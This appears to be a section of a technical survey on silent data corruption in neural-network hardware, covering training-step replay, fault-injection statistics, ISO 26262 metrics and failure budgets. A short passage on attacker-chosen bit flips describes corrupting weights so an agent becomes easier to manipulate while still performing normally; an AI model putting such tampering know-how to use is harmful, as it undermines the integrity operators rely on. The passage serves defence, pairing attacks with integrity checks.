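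In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated an intermittent fault by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix instructions on one GPU. In the detailed tests, they flipped bits during a random tenth of the training steps of a model with 60 million weights. Only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the final loss. Errors in the forward pass, which makes the prediction, mostly did little lasting harm. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, sometimes raised the gradient's length from about 2 to as much as 10^19, or to infinity.

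A common safeguard called gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. This is not enough when a fault makes one number in the gradient extremely large. If that number becomes 10^19, clipping divides every number by 10^19. The wrong number becomes 1 and the correct ones shrink to almost zero, so the step has a normal size but goes in the wrong direction.

### Repeating a training step

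If the training program notices such a step in time, it can undo it:

1. It keeps the weights and the optimiser's records from before the step.
2. It computes the new update and looks for warning signs, such as NaN or a sudden change in the gradient.
3. If it finds any, it discards the update, restores the saved values and repeats the step with the same data.

The optimiser is the part of the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It has to be restored too, because it remembers earlier gradients. The one Altenbernd and colleagues used, AdamW, keeps a running average for each weight:

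new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × gradient²

One wrong gradient would influence this average for roughly a thousand steps.

Altenbernd and colleagues report that detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest step effectively limited the damage in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. They object to an earlier method's fixed limit on gradients because healthy gradients vary widely and are sometimes extreme. They tested their own method on only one GPU. In a large job, the GPUs combine their gradients, so one bad gradient affects every copy of the model and all the copies have to go back a step.

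Repeating the step on the same chip works only if the fault has passed. A permanent fault, or an intermittent one that lasts through both attempts, sets off the alarm again, so the program has to move the work to another GPU. Smaller errors may never set off the alarm, and repeating steps does not correct those.

Finding the broken GPU is difficult because many of these faults appear only with certain data. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter, which automates their reruns of the original work, handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a two-stage system that checks for silent errors while training continues.

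Another approach is to compute everything twice. Large training jobs often do part of this already, because they save memory by discarding the activations from the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) compares the original and recomputed results, and uses idle GPU time to duplicate the remaining operations. On up to 32 H200 GPUs, its overhead was 3% to 14% compared with unprotected training. Like other duplication on a single chip, it can miss permanent faults.

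### What a customer can do through an API

Many people use language models only through an API, a service that receives a prompt and returns text. The provider controls the weights, the kernels and the GPUs, so the customer cannot add bounds or checksums, change the number format or retrain the model. Of Huang and colleagues' four remedies, the customer can directly use only the extra examples. These make each request longer, and the evidence for them comes mainly from one small model.

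The customer can also check the model's output. A length limit cuts off token storms. A program can reject badly formed commands and ask the model to try again, which gives it the same chance to recover that the agents had. Catching fluent mistakes requires checking the content, such as by running tests on generated code or asking a person to approve a payment.

A user can approximate computing the first token twice by sending the same request twice and comparing the final answers. But the provider may send both requests to the same faulty GPU, or reuse a corrupted KV cache for the repeated prompt. Many services also choose tokens partly at random, so two fault-free runs can produce different wording. Sending the second request to a different provider avoids the shared hardware, but most disagreements will then come from differences between the models. Users can also send test questions with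 known answers, but each question checks only the machine that receives it.

A customer cannot use any of these checks to determine whether a wrong answer came from faulty hardware. Wrong answers usually have other causes. Phi answered 16% of the BoolQ questions incorrectly with no fault, and an activation error in the first token, the stage where errors did the most harm, added less than five percentage points.

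## What can each level guarantee, and how should they be combined?

The table shows the best that known methods at each level can usually do about each type of fault. A particular product may do less. An A100, for example, corrects flipped bits in memory but has no documented check on its multiplications.

| Fault | Hardware level | Kernel level | Model level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Corrected: ECC repairs one flip per word | Detected: the product disagrees with sums saved earlier | Less harmful: bounds stop enormous activations, and spare copies often restore the value |
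| Flipped bit in a stored activation | Corrected: the same ECC covers it | Untouched, unless the kernel saved a checksum when it wrote the activation | Less harmful: bounds stop enormous values |
| Transient arithmetic error | Corrected: two circuits disagree and repeat the work | Corrected: row and column sums locate the wrong entry, if the error is larger than the rounding | Less harmful: bounds stop large errors, and training helps with some small ones |
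| Transient fault in control or addressing | Corrected: triplicated control logic outvotes it | Detected in part: sums reveal a wrong product, but not a layer that never ran | Mostly untouched: missing results can look like normal ones |
| Crash or hang | Detected: a watchdog timer runs out | Untouched: the checks stop with the program | Untouched: the checks stop with the program |
| Permanent defect | Corrected: spare units or a majority vote replace the wrong result | Detected: the sums keep disagreeing | Less harmful: retraining works around the defect, given a fault map |

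The owner of a fixed chip can use few hardware-level protections beyond an ECC setting and a watchdog outside the chip, so control faults are the hardest to cover. In the gate-level simulations for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, these faults mostly replaced results with zeros, which fall within any bound on activations.

Zhang and colleagues point out that methods that need little or no retraining are attractive when faults are rare, but at high fault rates their reliability drops sharply and their overhead rises.

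### Proofs, measured coverage and averages

Claims that a method corrects errors can rest on very different kinds of evidence. For ECC, there is a mathematical proof that SECDED corrects any single bit flip in a word, whatever value the word holds and whichever network uses it. The proof does not cover three flips in a word.

Software can offer the same kind of proof for stored weights. Ruiz García, in *On improving the robustness of CNNs using In-Parameter Zero-Space ECCs*, puts the check bits of an error-correcting code into weight bits that hardly affect the network, without retraining it. This proof does not cover errors in activations or arithmetic.

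Measured coverage is the share of injected faults that a protection detects or corrects. It comes with a confidence interval, as in the RedMulE-FT tests. Unlike a proof, it does not rule out faults that the protection misses.

Most papers on model-level protection report average accuracy, which is the weakest of these guarantees. Suppose a classifier keeps 92% accuracy in 99 runs with faults and falls to 10% in the hundredth. The average is still 91.18%, so the faults look almost harmless. A safety engineer needs to know how often accuracy collapses, and the average does not show that.

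### How many injections are enough?

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, observed that papers reporting random fault injections never stated how confident a reader could be in the results. They proposed a way to calculate the number of injections. If the number of possible faults is very large, it is

n = t² · p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of faults that do harm, e is the margin of error, and t depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%). If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest n. A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence then requires 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 16,641 injections. Halving the margin requires four times as many injections.

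If 20 of 1,000 injections do harm, the estimated rate of harm is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 2.9%. If none of n injections do harm, the upper limit is about 3/n, so it takes 300 harmless injections to show that the rate is below 1% and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Each injection counted must be a separate fault, so one flipped weight tested on 10,000 pictures counts only once.

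Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested statistical fault injection in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. They injected all 17.2 million possible stuck-at faults in the weights of their ResNet-20, which took about 37 days, and compared the results with those from samples.

The formula, adjusted for the finite number of faults, gives 16,625 injections for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. That is enough for the network as a whole but not for its separate layers. Only 27 of the injections fall in the first layer, so the margin there could be as wide as 25 percentage points. The average margin per layer was 1.57% for ResNet-20 and 3.28% for MobileNetV2. A developer who used such a sample to decide which layers to protect could easily choose the wrong ones.

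Ruospo and colleagues therefore sampled each bit position in each layer separately, using fewer injections for bits that change a weight only slightly. This took 207,837 injections and cut the average margin for ResNet-20 to 0.08%. *TreeFI* also groups the values by size and needs up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier method of this type.

No sample size gives information about faults outside the sampled population. Suppose that nine in ten of a chip's faults hit memory and one in ten hits control logic. A team injects 100,000 memory faults and finds that 1% do harm, with a margin below 0.1 percentage points. If half of the control faults do harm, the correct figure for the chip is

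0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Further memory injections would only narrow the interval around 1%. *TreeFI* states that it aims to reduce the number of injections, not to judge whether single-bit flips are realistic. The neutron-beam tests suggest that single-bit flips often understate the harm.

### What the car-safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Its fifth part, which ISO (2018) lists as due for revision, covers hardware. Developers who follow it evaluate how often random failures would violate a safety goal and how well the design handles faults.

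The failure rate, in FIT, counts only dangerous failures. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's faults that its safety mechanisms catch. For the whole design, the standard uses the single-point fault metric:

SPFM = 1 − (FIT of dangerous faults that nothing catches) / (total safety-related FIT)

A separate latent-fault metric covers faults that do harm only in combination with another fault. Renesas, a chip maker, gives the example of a broken clock monitor, which matters only when the clock also fails. A broken ECC decoder is similar.

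| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Below 100 FIT | Below 100 FIT | Below 10 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 90% |

A low failure rate does not imply good diagnostic coverage. Texas Instruments' *TCAN1164-Q1* (2021), a safety document for a small communication chip, estimates the chip's failure rate at 3.67 FIT, which is within the ASIL D limit. But the chip's single-point fault metric is 80.75%, below the ASIL B target, so a system that uses it may need further checks elsewhere. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), diagnostic coverage often determines whether a design complies.

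Detection also has to be fast enough. The standard defines a fault-tolerant time interval, which is the longest a fault can go uncontrolled before a hazard becomes possible. If that interval is 100 milliseconds, a weight check that runs once a second is too slow, even if it finds every wrong weight.

ISO (2024) added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors in AI components, systematic errors, and "output insufficiencies", such as a fault-free network failing to recognise a pedestrian. The final draft's contents list includes error and fault models, examples of protective architectures, the role of numerical targets in a safety argument, and how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems.

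The specification concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to ISO's summary, does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is therefore unlikely to give a coverage figure for range restriction or duplicated channels.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028.

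### Can software on an ordinary chip earn credit?

In principle, ISO 26262 allows developers to integrate systems that were not designed to the standard, as long as they adapt the safety process. Software checks can also count towards diagnostic coverage, but the developer has to show which hardware faults they catch.

Rodriguez Condia, Augusto da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Using STLs for Effective In-field Test of GPUs*, evaluated self-test libraries, small programs that exercise a chip's circuits and compare the results with known answers. They simulated permanent faults in an open model of a GPU core based on an old NVIDIA design, and the tests detected 92.6% of them. Undetected faults accounted for 0.57 of an estimated 10.08 FIT (failures per billion hours of operation). This gave a single-point fault metric of 94.27%, enough for the automotive safety level ASIL B without any change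 to the circuits.

The tests found every fault in the register files, which held 60% of all possible faults, but only about 58% of the faults in two control units. Without the register files, overall coverage would be about 82%. The study left out main memory and memory controllers, and the GPU model has no caches. Like HyCA's scans, periodic self-tests miss most transient errors.

Rodriguez Condia and colleagues could measure this coverage because they had the GPU's design, which the owner of a commercial GPU lacks. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) reports the same obstacle in aviation, where makers of off-the-shelf parts do not disclose the development records that engineers need to demonstrate compliance. Checked kernels are easier to assess because a developer can inject errors into their results. In *On the Safe Deployment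 of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* (2022), Fernández, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues added several checks to NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and evaluated the checks' diagnostic coverage and effect on speed.

The protective software must itself meet the standard. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a software component takes on the highest ASIL of the safety requirements it implements. If the safety case relied on a few lines of PyTorch that clip activations, those lines would need to be developed as carefully as other safety software at that level.

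That paper also describes an exception for parts already proven in use, which can bypass the standard's development process if field records show incident rates below 1 FIT for ASIL D or below 100 FIT for ASIL B. Even with no incidents, showing a rate below 1 FIT at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of operation, or 340,000 devices running for a year. Silent errors may also be missing from the field records because people didn't notice them.

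To include model-level protection in the safety calculation, engineers must convert average accuracy into a coverage figure, which depends heavily on the test. DieHardNet cut harmful errors by 99% in its best instruction-level result but by as little as 16% in the neutron beam, so a safety case that used the 99% figure would greatly overstate the protection.

A common way to use a powerful chip with few safety features is to supervise it from outside. Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023), in *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, consider such chips usable in a system with a safe state if a separate high-integrity microcontroller can manage all errors and bring the system to that state in time. In a partly automated car, this may mean handing control to the driver or stopping somewhere safe. NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin platform includes such a microcontroller.

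Abella and colleagues propose a more capable supervisor, called a safety island, which could also run watchdogs, test the main chip and organise repeated computations on it. A system with no safe state, such as one that must keep an aircraft flying, needs enough redundancy to continue working after a fault.

### A failure budget

A simple budget shows where more protection would help most. For each part of the chip, the remaining failure rate is

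remaining FIT = original FIT × (1 − coverage)

The rates and coverage figures below are invented. We assume that every uncaught fault is dangerous and that the system reaches a safe state whenever it detects an error it cannot correct. In both versions, model-level protection covers 50% of arithmetic faults.

| Part of the chip | Original FIT | Remaining with ECC (99% memory coverage) | Remaining without ECC (90% memory coverage by the model) |
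|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Control | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,120 | 80 | 170 |

With ECC, the single-point fault metric of 92.9% and the failure rate of 80 FIT both meet the ASIL B targets if no other component uses up the allowance. Without ECC, the metric is 84.8%, and both it and the failure rate miss the targets.

Once ECC is on, arithmetic is the largest remaining source of failures. If checksums in the kernels raised arithmetic coverage from 50% to 90%, the total would fall from 80 to 40 FIT. Adding the model's memory protection to ECC would reduce the total by at most 9 FIT, and only if the model handles the multi-bit errors that ECC misses as well as it handles ordinary bit flips.

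The control logic has the lowest original failure rate, but perfectly protecting only memory and arithmetic would still leave 20 FIT, twice the ASIL D limit.

The result also depends heavily on the coverage estimates. Without ECC, if the model covers 60% of real memory faults instead of the 90% measured in simulation, the total rises from 170 to 470 FIT. A sampling interval does not account for this gap between simulated and real coverage, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with pessimistic figures.

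### Faults that an attacker chooses

A failure budget does not cover attacks, because an attacker's bit flips are not random events with a known rate. A targeted flip can ruin even a network that tolerates random flips well on average. Suppose that 100 of a network's 93 million weight bits would each ruin it if flipped. A random flip has about a 1 in 930,000 chance of hitting one of them, so a test with 100,000 random injections would probably miss them all. An attacker who knows the weights can find one of these bits and flip it.

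Some attacks only work when several bits are flipped together. There are about 6 × 10^93 ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million, so random testing has practically no chance of finding the combination that broke the 8-bit classifier mentioned earlier. An attacker does not need to try them all, because gradients show which weights have the most influence.

ECC makes such attacks harder, because a silent change usually takes at least three flips in the same word. An attacker can still stop the program with two flips. ECC does not protect against an intruder who changes a weight through an ordinary write.

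An integrity check can detect both kinds of change. The software computes either a cryptographic hash of the weights or a checksum that uses a secret key, then compares the result with a stored value. With a well-designed 64-bit keyed checksum, an attacker without the key has about one chance in 1.8 × 10^19 of making altered weights pass.

The key and the stored value must be out of the attacker's reach, which is difficult if the attacker controls the whole computer. The model can also give wrong answers between a change to its weights and the next check. For a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, just reading the 14 GB takes 7 milliseconds at two terabytes per second, so checking before every token would slow text generation considerably. The check does not cover activations or the KV cache, because their correct values are not known in advance.

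Bounds on activations block the easiest attack, a single exponent flip. An attacker can still use several smaller changes, such as the 13 flips that broke the 8-bit classifier. Bounds may increase the number of flips an attacker needs, but they do not guarantee a minimum level of accuracy.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. The harmful flip that Rubey and colleagues chose made an agent easier to manipulate without reducing its success at its intended tasks.

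### Choosing protection for a device

The same procedure works for most devices:

1. Decide which wrong outputs would do harm, and how quickly the system must react to them.
2. Estimate the failure rates of memory, arithmetic and control, using the supplier's data where possible.
3. Subtract the faults that the existing hardware already corrects or detects.
4. Protect the part with the highest remaining rate, starting with exact correction or detection where the device allows it.
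5. Inject faults into the compiled network, as close to the hardware as possible, and recalculate with cautious coverage figures.
6. Consider deliberate attacks separately.

For a data-centre GPU, the first step is to check that ECC is on. With ECC on, protecting stored weights in the model adds little, so the next step is to protect the arithmetic. An owner who can replace the kernels should use checksums, preferably ones that check results before rounding. For language models, FT2's bounds add little overhead, although they do not protect the first token. An owner who cannot change the kernels can rerun a sample of requests on another GPU and regularly test the GPU with inputs whose answers are known.

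Restarts, checkpoints and spare GPUs deal with crashes. If several customers share the GPU, the owner should also restrict access to memory and check the weights with a keyed checksum. In a safety-critical system, a separate controller should be able to stop the machine or switch to a backup.

For an edge device without ECC, errors in the stored weights are usually the largest risk. If the board has not been chosen, one with ECC is worth considering first. Otherwise, the developer can keep the original weights in flash memory, check the working copy at intervals shorter than the permitted reaction time, and reload any part that has changed. Storing and computing in 8-bit integers limits the damage between checks. The remaining floating-point numbers, such as scale factors, need their own copies or checks.

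Bounds are most useful in layers that stay in floating point. A second copy of the last layer takes little memory in many classifiers and protects the class scores directly. Test inputs with known answers can reveal control faults like the one that may have caused the repeated "bird". After a failed test, the device should reload the accelerator's instructions as well as the weights. An external watchdog can restart a frozen device.

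A licensed hard core offers more options until the customer's chip goes into production. The customer should ask the supplier for a list of the core's failure modes, their rates and the coverage of any built-in checks. Synopsys' *Achieving Systematic ASIL D ISO 26262 Compliance for Automotive SoCs* says that suppliers of safety cores provide such an analysis along with a safety manual. The supplier may have designed the core for assumed conditions, so the customer has to confirm that those conditions match the actual product.

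The customer can then add ECC to the memory outside the core. If arithmetic or control faults are still too frequent, the customer can add a comparator and a second core that runs slightly behind the first. This detects both kinds of fault better than any change to the model can. If there is no room for a second core, the customer can run important inferences twice and use a self-test library to look for permanent faults. Control faults that neither method catches still count toward the budget at their full rate.
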